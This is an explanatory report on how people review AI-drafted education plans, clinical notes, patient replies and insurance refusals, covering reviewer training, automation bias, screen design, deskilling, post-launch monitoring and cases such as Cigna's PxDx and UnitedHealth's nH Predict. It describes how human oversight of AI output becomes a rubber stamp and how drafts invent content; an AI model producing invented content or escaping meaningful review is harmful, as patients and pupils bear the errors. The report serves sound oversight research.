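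The reviewer should also know how the software fails. Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University quoted in The Hospitalist, says software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations tends to fill gaps with plausible wording. It can also record only what someone says aloud, so if a nurse sees a bruise and doesn't mention it, the note will leave it out. A nurse who knows this can add what she saw but didn't say before she checks the note for mistakes.

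How much time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS gives the example that deciding whether a driver is breaking the law takes longer than confirming that a photograph shows a person driving. In a school, checking a pupil's date of birth takes seconds, while deciding whether a goal is ambitious enough may take a quarter of an hour. If a manager allows two minutes for each, the reviewer can check the date properly but probably can't assess the goal.

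Reviewers may have formal authority to overrule software but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could officially change a person's category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A clinic can state in writing that a therapist may reject any draft without asking permission, but it should also expect some rejections to be mistaken. Reviewers may hesitate to overrule software because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, and one public reprimand could lead a whole team to approve everything.

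The organisation's targets also affect what reviewers try to achieve. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax and benefit records and produced debt notices. Staff could stop a wrong notice, but many processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests first. A health insurer whose nurses review software's refusals of home care should therefore not judge those nurses by how much money they save.

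### What to teach

The EDPS recommends seven elements of training. The examples are for a school whose software drafts education plans and raises alerts about pupils at risk.

| Element | Example in a school |
|---|---|
| How the system works, and its limits | The plan generator has only what the teacher types in, and may invent the rest |
| Cases in which it failed, and how to respond | Teachers study drafts that gave pupils needs they did not have |
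| The steps the reviewer must take | Each teacher knows how to reject a draft and where to record the reason |
| The means of regaining control | The counsellor knows how to cancel an alert and whom to phone |
| The aim of the review, and which errors matter most | Missing a pupil in danger is worse than an unnecessary conversation |
| Criteria for matters without one right answer | The staff agree on what makes a goal ambitious enough |
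| Adjustment for experience | A new teacher first practises writing goals without software |

Criteria are easy to leave out because experienced staff feel they know a good plan when they see one. They may discover how much they disagree only when they judge the same draft. NYU Langone, a New York health system, has a written "4Cs" standard that clinical notes should be complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation free", meaning they contain nothing invented, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Attending physicians rated AI-originated drafts higher than others for completeness and about the same for conciseness and cohesion. A school would have to add a criterion for whether an education plan suits the child.

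### What current courses cover

Many clinicians have had no training in AI. In one Iranian hospital cohort cited in *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, 94.3% of nurses reported none, though this is weak evidence about nurses in other countries. Where courses exist, they are often short and general. Fifth-year medical students in *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* attended a three-hour workshop on clinical reasoning, cognitive biases, writing prompts and verifying ChatGPT's answers. The researchers measured the students' AI literacy through self-report.

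*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online course taken by 87 university educators. The course covered what AI can and cannot do, ethics, prompts and the evaluation of outputs, and the educators also built and tested their own chatbots. Xiao and colleagues note that evidence for such training comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They instead analysed more than 17,000 messages to and from 214 of these chatbots, and found that the educators' tests did not match the way other people used the chatbots. A teacher who tests a homework helper with clear, calm questions may learn little about how it will respond to a confused or angry thirteen-year-old.

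Reviewers can still have basic misunderstandings about software after a training course. Indonesia's education ministry provides initial training, but *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) reports that many teachers still think of ChatGPT as a search engine. A chatbot composes new text instead of finding existing pages, and a teacher who thinks it looked up a pupil's reading level has less reason to check the level herself. The researchers recommend longer courses that deal directly with misconceptions about accuracy, invented content, bias and privacy.

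Short courses make people feel more capable. In *Beyond the Black Box*, internal medicine residents took a 30-minute workshop in which they prompted a chatbot about an invented patient, compared its answers and learned a method for appraising them. The share who were confident that they could critically appraise AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, and 53 residents answered before the workshop but only 44 after, so some of the change may come from who replied. Nobody tested whether the residents found more errors. If they did not, the extra confidence could do harm, because a confident reviewer may check less.

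### Whether training helps people find errors

General training has a poor record where researchers measured performance. Flawed advice misled physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues even though they had taken a 20-hour course. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy after specific training. Untrained people might have done worse, but a clinic should not treat a training certificate as proof that someone can review automated decisions.

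*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a French school. It compared 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop explained why chatbots give wrong or incomplete answers and had pupils practise judging and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. Both groups accepted good prompts about equally often, so the workshop seems to have made pupils more discerning and not just more suspicious.

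The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop also did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is most of what a reviewer does. But the pupils' questionnaire answers did not reliably predict their behaviour or performance, which is a good reason to doubt courses that report only participants' confidence.

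#### Practice on the tool's own errors

Training can also focus on the mistakes a particular tool makes. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which patterns to teach. Coverage is the share of the tool's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right outputs that fit it.

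Suppose a school checks 200 old drafts and finds serious errors in 40. Of the 25 drafts for pupils who do not speak, 15 were wrong and 10 were right. The pattern "pupil does not speak" therefore has a coverage of 15/40, or 38%, and an error ratio of 15/10, or 1.5. Another pattern, "draft longer than a page", fits 28 wrong drafts and 92 right ones. Its coverage is 70%, but its error ratio is only 0.3, so teachers who followed a warning about long drafts would mostly check good ones. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum ratio of 0.5 in their analysis, which means at least one wrong output in three. They add that a lower ratio may justify a warning where errors are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

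Researchers tested whether teaching people about an AI model's strengths and weaknesses helped them predict when it would fail. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, decided whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. They then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail, but there was no untaught group for comparison, and seeing the questions twice may have helped. Some participants also applied the lessons too widely. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy at predicting failure fell from 64% to 12%.

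This experiment was based on an earlier one by Mozannar and colleagues, which measured whether people gave more correct answers with the model's help after similar teaching. They did when classifying images but not when answering written questions with a language model. Stringham and colleagues argue that people may know that a model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question themselves. Similarly, a teacher who suspects that a drafted sensory goal is wrong but knows nothing about sensory needs can reject it, but someone else will have to write a better one.

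Error patterns also change with the software. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five patterns that met the threshold, covering 38% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, covering 11%. As tools improve, their remaining errors may be more scattered and harder to teach as rules, and training based on an old version can lead reviewers to look for errors in the wrong places.

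Trainers should choose the drafts that teachers practise on, mixing faulty ones with good ones. If 5% of a tool's drafts are faulty, a teacher who practises on 20 random drafts has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors. The mix should include enough good drafts that a teacher can't do well by rejecting everything. Trainers should also tell teachers that errors are rarer in real use than in the practice sessions.

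Feedback can mislead reviewers if the answer key is wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI's wrong readings of medical images. By the original answer key, this happened in 15.6% of trials. The figure fell to 11.4% when the researchers left out 23 ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when they replaced the key with an independent radiologists' standard. Half of the apparent over-reliance had come from the images and the key. Two experienced colleagues should agree that there was an error before a school tells a teacher she missed it.

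#### Simulation

In a simulation, reviewers work through realistic cases without knowing which outputs contain planted errors. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues recommend such exercises for clinicians who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did not test them (*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, 2026). The EDPS cites a study of industrial process control as evidence that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias.

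Reviewers can also use a simulation to practise asking for help and resisting pressure from others. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, clinicians reviewed patients in a mock intensive care unit, where an AI tool sometimes made unsafe recommendations, such as giving a patient with high blood pressure much more of a drug that raises it. The researchers recorded whether clinicians rejected the advice or asked for senior help, and whether another person could persuade them to change their first decision. A school could run a similar exercise in an hour, with a teacher reviewing a draft plan that contains a deliberate error while a colleague, playing a busy head of department, tells her that the plan looks fine and the parents are waiting.

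Simulation seems to be the best way to prepare reviewers to refuse under pressure, and practice on real errors seems to be the best way to teach them what a particular tool gets wrong. There is no evidence for either method from reviewers of education plans or therapy goals. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found some support for tool-specific training. Studies that trained people on the tool itself, including its explanations and signs of uncertainty, reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices.

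### Help on the screen

Screen layout can make careful review easier or harder. The EDPS warns that even the colours used to display a decision may encourage hasty acceptance. A large green "Approve" button above a small grey "Edit" link is one example. The EDPS also advises against showing too much information at once, and against language so simple that it hides what the reviewer needs to know.

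The most useful aid is probably a link from each statement in a draft to its source, because it shortens the check that reviewers already do best, comparing a statement with a record. If a draft says a boy reads 70 words a minute, one click should open the dated test. Links do not show what a draft leaves out, so the screen could also list recent records that the draft does not use, such as four incident reports from October.

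#### Explanations

Explaining the software's advice may not help reviewers spot errors, though many people expect it to. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues that used written cases. Predictions from a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent the harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations significantly reduced the clinicians' accuracy.

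The format of an explanation seems to matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied people making decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Adding the AI's written reasoning made participants more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, maps marking the areas of an X-ray that influenced the software tended to make participants less sure of their diagnosis.

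Strong and colleagues' review included 53 studies that dealt with explanations or uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that visual or case-based explanations made outputs easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the software. Some studies reported both. Many of the 53 did not focus on cases where the software was wrong, which is when reviewers most need help.

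An explanation probably helps when the reviewer can check it faster than she could do the whole task. She can confirm "Third-grade level, from the test on 12 September" in a few seconds. "This goal builds on his emerging strengths in comprehension" contains nothing she can check, though it may well make the goal more persuasive. A school choosing software should ask for explanations that cite a specific record, and switch off any other explanations if it can.

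#### Signs of uncertainty

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers confidence scores, but software could instead withhold its least reliable predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see inaccurate predictions and 134 to a version that withheld them. Withholding reduced the harm from wrong advice, but when the software gave no prediction, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. In an exploratory analysis, this increase appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice before.

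Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as reassurance. If so, the screen should replace the blank space with a plain statement that the software has no reliable prediction and the clinician must judge the case without it. Training should include a few cases with no prediction.

#### Options and outlines

People shown several possible answers can still follow an AI model's wrong suggestion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when researchers split the questions into smaller parts and people answered those without seeing the model's answers.

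That result gives some indirect support to Foo Law Lab's proposal for outlines that a trained person has to complete. The software might write "Present level: ___. Source: ___. Why this target: ___" and leave the teacher to fill in the blanks from the file. Filling them in takes longer than approving finished prose, and a hurried teacher could still paste in text from another chatbot.

Reviewers can also compare their own words with the software's. Therapy students in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) saw AI feedback beside individual replies they had written to a simulated client. They engaged with this feedback nine times as much as with feedback on a whole session, and tended to combine the AI's suggestions with their own ideas instead of copying them. Some at first regarded the feedback as authoritative. The trial did not measure whether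 the students noticed bad suggestions.

### Second reviewers and supervision

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle and distinguishes two versions. In a sequential review, a second person confirms or challenges the first one's decision. In a parallel review, two people judge the same case without knowing each other's view.

Suppose 100 plans contain an error and each reviewer working alone would catch 60. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second would catch 24 of the 40 the first missed, for a total of 84. But the remaining errors are usually harder to spot, and a second reviewer who sees her colleague's signature may check less carefully. If she caught only ten of the 40, the pair would catch 70, for nearly twice the work. In parallel review, neither reviewer sees the other's signature, but both may still miss the same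 hard errors, so it helps to choose people with different knowledge, such as a teacher and a speech therapist.

Few small clinics have the resources to do this for every output. They could reserve it for new medicines, refusals of care and plans for people who cannot object. A therapist who works alone might exchange a few anonymised plans each month with someone at another clinic, if privacy rules allow.

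A supervisor answers reviewers' questions about doubtful cases, backs reviewers who reject an output, and reads some approved drafts with the person who approved them. New reviewers need most of this attention. In Rainey and colleagues' study, wrong feedback from the software reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

### Loss of skill

Someone who mostly checks software's work may gradually lose the ability to do the work herself, and with it the ability to judge the software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths. When working without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations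 before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or working conditions may explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

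| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced, after adjusting for differences between patients. Some less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule one out.

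Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss may be temporary. Even if it is, reviewers in a clinic that uses software every day are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and they need their own judgement most when the software is wrong or out of service.

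Software can also help people improve their skills. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians received warnings about possible errors in their own decisions. Over time they made fewer of the common mistakes even before a warning appeared. These clinicians acted before the software commented, whereas a teacher who edits drafted goals starts from the software's work. The order may well affect whether people keep a skill, though these studies did not compare the two. Strong and colleagues found that researchers seldom discuss loss of skill and have not evaluated it systematically over time.

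### A plan for a small school or clinic

The plan below is for six teachers or therapists who review drafts from one tool. It takes each of them about five hours at the start and two hours a term after that.

| Step | Time | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written authority | 30 minutes | The manager signs a page stating that reviewers may reject any draft, and explains it to everyone | Cases of failure, such as the Polish job centres, but no trials |
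| How the tool works | 1 hour | Staff learn what information it has, what it may invent and why it is not a search engine | Mixed: a workshop changed pupils' behaviour, but trained physicians still followed wrong advice |
| Practice on real drafts | 2 hours | Each person reviews 12 drafts, five of them faulty, and gets feedback after each | Indirect: people learned to predict a model's failures, but not always to answer better with its help |
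| Simulation | 1 hour | Each person reviews a draft with a planted error while a colleague presses for approval | Indirect, from process control |
| Screen and records | 30 minutes | Staff practise opening the source beside the draft and noting their own view first | Fairly good for comparing facts with a source, mixed for noting one's own view first |
| Second reader | As needed | A colleague with different knowledge reads the few plans that could do most harm | Plausible but untested for plans |
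| Work without software | 1 hour a term | Each person writes one goal or plan from the records alone | Conflicting results from colonoscopy, none from schools |
| Refresher | 1 hour a term | Staff discuss recent errors, and repeat the practice if the tool has changed | Untested |

Preparing the 12 drafts may take a day. The faulty ones should come from the tool's real output, with identifying details removed, and at least two should leave out something important. Once staff are reviewing real cases, deliberately adding errors to some drafts can show whether they still catch such faults.

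A clinic that can spare only two hours should spend them on the practice drafts. The manager can sign the page about authority in a few minutes, and the practice will show which staff need more help. If one therapist misses four of the five faulty drafts, a colleague should review alongside her until she improves.

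## What happens to review in daily use

A reviewer who does well on practice drafts may do worse in an ordinary week, with more to read and less time for each draft. Surveys and computer logs record how often staff use the software's output, and sometimes how quickly they act on it, but rarely whether anyone noticed an error. Most of the evidence about daily review is therefore indirect.

### What the special education survey asked

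The most widely quoted figures on schools come from the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey of 275 licensed special education teachers. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) gives the results for the 2024-25 school year. The questions covered IEPs and 504 plans. A 504 plan sets out accommodations for pupils with disabilities who may not need special education.

| Use of AI for an IEP or 504 plan | Share of teachers |
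|---|---|
| Any use | 57% |
| Finding trends in progress to help set goals | 31% |
| Summarising a plan | 30% |
| Choosing accommodations | 28% |
| Writing only the narrative part | 21% |
| Writing a plan in full | 15% |

The last row represents about 41 teachers who said they had used AI to write a plan "in full". The published results do not report what they did next. The row would count a teacher who generated one complete draft and spent two hours correcting it before taking it to the parents the same as a teacher who pasted in every plan unread.

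NPR described the 15% as teachers who had been relying entirely on AI, and some later accounts added that no human had reviewed the plans. The survey supports neither claim, though some of the 41 may have skipped the check. Ariana Aboulafia of the center warns in Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns* that the figures do not give the share of teachers who develop whole plans with AI, since some use it only for the narrative or for ideas about accommodations. Her warning applies more to the 57% than to the 15%.

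Changes in the survey's wording also make the growth since the previous year less certain. Any use rose from 39% to 57%, and writing a plan in full rose from 8% to 15%. The earlier survey asked about "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform", while the later one asked about AI in general, so some teachers may have counted tools they would have left out before. The later survey also added 504 plans to the question for part of the sample, but this probably made little difference, because teachers asked only about IEPs gave similar answers.

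Few teachers in the survey had been trained to review AI output. Of the 806 teachers of all subjects in the main sample, 17% said that training had covered how to monitor and check AI systems, for example by reviewing grades that AI had assigned, and 14% had learned what to do when a tool seemed to give wrong or biased results. And 24% said that AI had appeared automatically in a tool they already used, so some teachers are reviewing the output of AI they did not choose.

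### Where the saved time came from

Teachers who use AI every week may save up to six weeks over a school year, according to research cited by the center and reported by K-12 Dive. Whether that would leave them plenty of time for checking, as a school might expect, depends on whose time the software saved.

Casey Celeste's plans used to take four to six hours each. She described writing them "on your own time" and told Edutopia that she had gone three years without planning time or a lunch break. Mary Acebu used to reach her classroom at 6:30 for pupils who arrived at 8, and often went home in the dark with paperwork. She now arrives half an hour before her pupils, leaves just after the last bell, and says she has more time to talk to them. These gains are valuable to both teachers, but much of the time the software saved had been unpaid, so it did not give their schools spare paid hours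 to assign to review.

A manager can easily overlook that the time software saves may have been unpaid. Suppose a teacher writes 20 plans a year, all in the evening, and software cuts the time for each from five hours to two. She has saved 60 hours. If the school treats those as free working hours and gives her more pupils, it fills evenings it never paid for with work, and the quickest way for her to get them back is to check the plans less.

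Paul Stone, a special educator at Acebu's school for 22 years, was sceptical of AI until the number of pupils he served rose sharply. He then tried Acebu's chatbot and called it an amazing time-saver, though he said he still had to check everything. Aboulafia calls such tools a "Band-Aid" for overworked teachers. Teachers who adopt software because they have too much to do also have the least time to review its output.

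If a district announces that drafting a plan now takes 45 minutes, parents and school boards should ask what the figure includes. That may be enough time to produce a draft and tidy the wording, but it is probably too short if the teacher must also trace each fact to its source, test the pupil's current reading level and talk to the family. The district should also say how long the same teachers took before, and whether they measured the time or estimated it.

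### Drafted replies to patients

Clinics have better data than schools, because their record systems log what staff do with each AI-drafted reply to a patient. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used such logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the health system refined its instructions to the software.

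The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 19.4% usage rate probably counts only messages that staff answered, because the researchers call it low. If so, staff used about four of every 100 drafts. The unneeded drafts gave staff more to look at. Replies went out 6.76% sooner with the drafts, which would be about 40 minutes on a ten-hour wait, but staff needed slightly more steps to send them.

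Such low use hardly looks like automation bias, but it doesn't show that staff review the drafts. A nurse who leaves a draft unused may have read it and found a fault, or she may have ignored it and written her own reply. Ignoring drafts protects patients from the software's errors if the nurse's own replies are sound. Errors in the drafts that staff do use can still harm patients, and a log of use does not record how many of those drafts were wrong.

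Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*). They compared AI-drafted replies with what clinicians write. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The draft contained no obvious falsehood, so the physician had to think about the patient, not just check each statement, to come up with that question.

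The researchers used the amount of editing as a measure of workload and have not yet studied how long doctors spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may take longer than if she wrote the reply herself, and guesses that doctors must need to change less than 30% of a draft before drafts bring a substantial benefit.

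A simple calculation gives similar thresholds. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to look through the patient's record, two minutes to write a reply, and half a minute to read a draft.

| What the doctor does | Record | Reading the draft | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the reply herself | 2 min | none | 2 min | 4 min |
| Rewrites 75% of the draft | 2 min | 0.5 min | 1.5 min | 4 min |
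| Rewrites 30% of the draft | 2 min | 0.5 min | 0.6 min | 3.1 min |
| Sends the draft without opening the record | none | 0.5 min | none | 0.5 min |

With these figures, a good draft saves a careful doctor less than a minute, while skipping the record saves her three and a half minutes. A large drop in time per message may therefore come from better drafts or from less review, so a clinic that reports one should find out whether its doctors still open the record.

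Heavy editing and no editing can both be bad signs. If doctors rewrite most drafts, the software is probably producing poor ones, and doctors may focus on shortening paragraphs instead of looking for the missing question. If they change nothing, the drafts may be excellent, or nobody may be reading them. Even moderate editing doesn't prove that doctors are reviewing the drafts, as the experiment with faulty drafts showed.

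It helps to know why people made their edits, because removing an apology is a matter of taste, while adding a question about pregnancy changes the patient's care. The Dartmouth team found that adapting the software to each physician's communication style reduced editing by 26%. This should save time, but it could also make a wrong draft harder to spot because it will sound like the physician.

### After the launch

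Someone also has to monitor how software performs over months, but hospitals' published accounts give little sign that clinicians do this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the software after launch.

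The 12 studies in the review contain no tested model of clinician oversight that a hospital could use, but that is not enough to support Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Researchers often write about a new tool soon after its launch, and a hospital may hold a monthly safety meeting that no paper mentions.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals lacked continuous checks for drift, meaning a change in the software's performance as patients or working practices change. And 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. A hospital can also monitor software without involving clinicians. Technicians who check only that the software is running and that its scores look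 normal would not know if nurses had stopped reading the alerts.

A well-equipped organisation can oversee an AI system continuously. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent built into a hospital's electronic health records, with a single system for collecting clinicians' feedback, running controlled experiments, and tracking technical faults and costs. Its developers say they know of no earlier published example that combined all of these. This one example doesn't show that an ordinary clinic could afford the same oversight. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of oversight after deployment, also found that the strongest evidence came from a few studies, mostly in high-income countries and in technically mature services such as radiology.

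Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration spent a year reviewing AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the agency found inadequate monitoring, a lack of transparency and scope creep in some products. It also reports that the agency would begin compliance action against some suppliers.

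Software that talks to patients directly is especially hard to oversee because no clinician mediates the exchange. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, warns that reviewing every message is impractical and leads to errors from fatigue, while occasional unplanned review misses important failures. It advises therapists to ask how often people review conversations, how they select them and what happens when they find a problem. If the company's reviewers have reported problems for a year and the software's replies and alert thresholds have never changed, the reviews probably haven't protected anyone.

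### When insurers review care

Health insurers use software to help decide whether to pay for care, and they usually answer criticism by pointing out that a doctor makes or signs each refusal. Three American cases show that a doctor's involvement can leave many questions about the review unanswered. In each case, some facts are well documented and others remain allegations.

#### Doctors' signatures on batches of claims

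In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When the two did not match, a company doctor could sign the refusal in a batch with others. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that staff did not open the patients' files.

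Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx uses simple matching, not AI, and is meant to speed up payment for routine, low-cost care. It also said PxDx does not stop anyone from getting treatment because the review comes afterwards. A patient can still receive an unexpected bill. Patients have sued, alleging that Cigna broke its promise that a doctor would judge medical necessity. A judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025, which means those claims are legally plausible, not that the patients have proved them.

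Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the time spent is strong evidence that the doctors did not read the files before signing, whatever a court decides about the law. The refusals may still have been correct under Cigna's rules, but if so, that was due to the matching and not the doctor's signature.

#### Predicted length of stay

The second dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The insurer UnitedHealth owns the tool's maker, naviHealth. Families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and cut off payment too early.

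The lawsuit alleges an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. This is weak evidence about refusals in general, because the lawsuit also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases. If an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 20 patients appeal and 18 win, then 18 refusals were wrong and nobody has re-examined the other 9,980. Those unexamined refusals should worry the insurer too, since patients who have just left hospital are often too ill to appeal.

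UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. It says that physicians decide on refusals using Medicare's rules. A judge dismissed most of the legal claims in February 2025 but let the families pursue their argument that the company had broken its contracts with patients.

Drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees, the medical news site STAT reported that managers told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. On a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. That target leaves case managers little room to act on what they learn about a patient, even if the company officially calls the prediction a guide.

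In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusals of such care had risen from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company said the report mischaracterised its practices. The cause of the increase is less clear, because the insurer changed several things about its reviews in those years.

#### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review approval requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. If a provider does not request approval in advance,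 the claim is reviewed before payment.

The agency pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care. Critics, including doctors' groups and members of Congress, say that this rewards refusals. The agency replies that a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, and that payment also depends on the quality of the companies' work. It also says that it will audit the companies, and that the pilot excludes emergency care and does not change what Medicare covers.

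Critics predict that the payment method will lead to wrongful refusals. Audits could test that prediction if they covered both appealed and unappealed refusals. The requirement for a clinician is a weak reply by itself, because doctors signed Cigna's refusals too. It would be more reassuring to know how many minutes clinicians spend on each refusal, how often they disagree with the software, and whether anyone questions them when they do.

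### Is the review symbolic?

In a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that "human-in-the-loop" oversight in health care reassures more than it protects. According to Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, they give three reasons. Health AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. A single reviewer, whom policies treat as neutral, may miss harms to people disadvantaged in more than one way, such as a poor patient who is also disabled. And clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the software.

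The evidence from daily use supports the last reason best. Cigna's doctors could not have examined the files in the time they spent, and STAT's account of UnitedHealth describes pressure to agree with a prediction. The viewpoint adds that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that a policy of constant human oversight is unrealistic and may increase risk. A ministry that counts on such review might approve software it would otherwise reject.

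The New York logs are harder to reconcile with the argument. Staff there left most drafts unused, and the physician who asked about pregnancy plainly did more than approve. These clinicians were busy too, but they could ignore a draft without consequences for themselves, and they would have to deal with the patient's next message if the reply was poor. An insurer's doctor never meets the patient, and her employer saves money when she agrees with a refusal. "Symbolic" therefore describes only some reviews well, and a reviewer's incentives and freedom to disagree are probably a better guide to which ones than the presence of a person.

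These data mostly don't test the other two reasons. Neither the message studies nor the insurance figures show whether reviewers miss more errors for some groups of patients. Dartmouth reports that people over 55 sent 65% of the messages, but not whether the drafts for them were worse. The concern is reasonable because the generated education plans differed by sex and religion. A clinic could investigate it by comparing corrections across groups.

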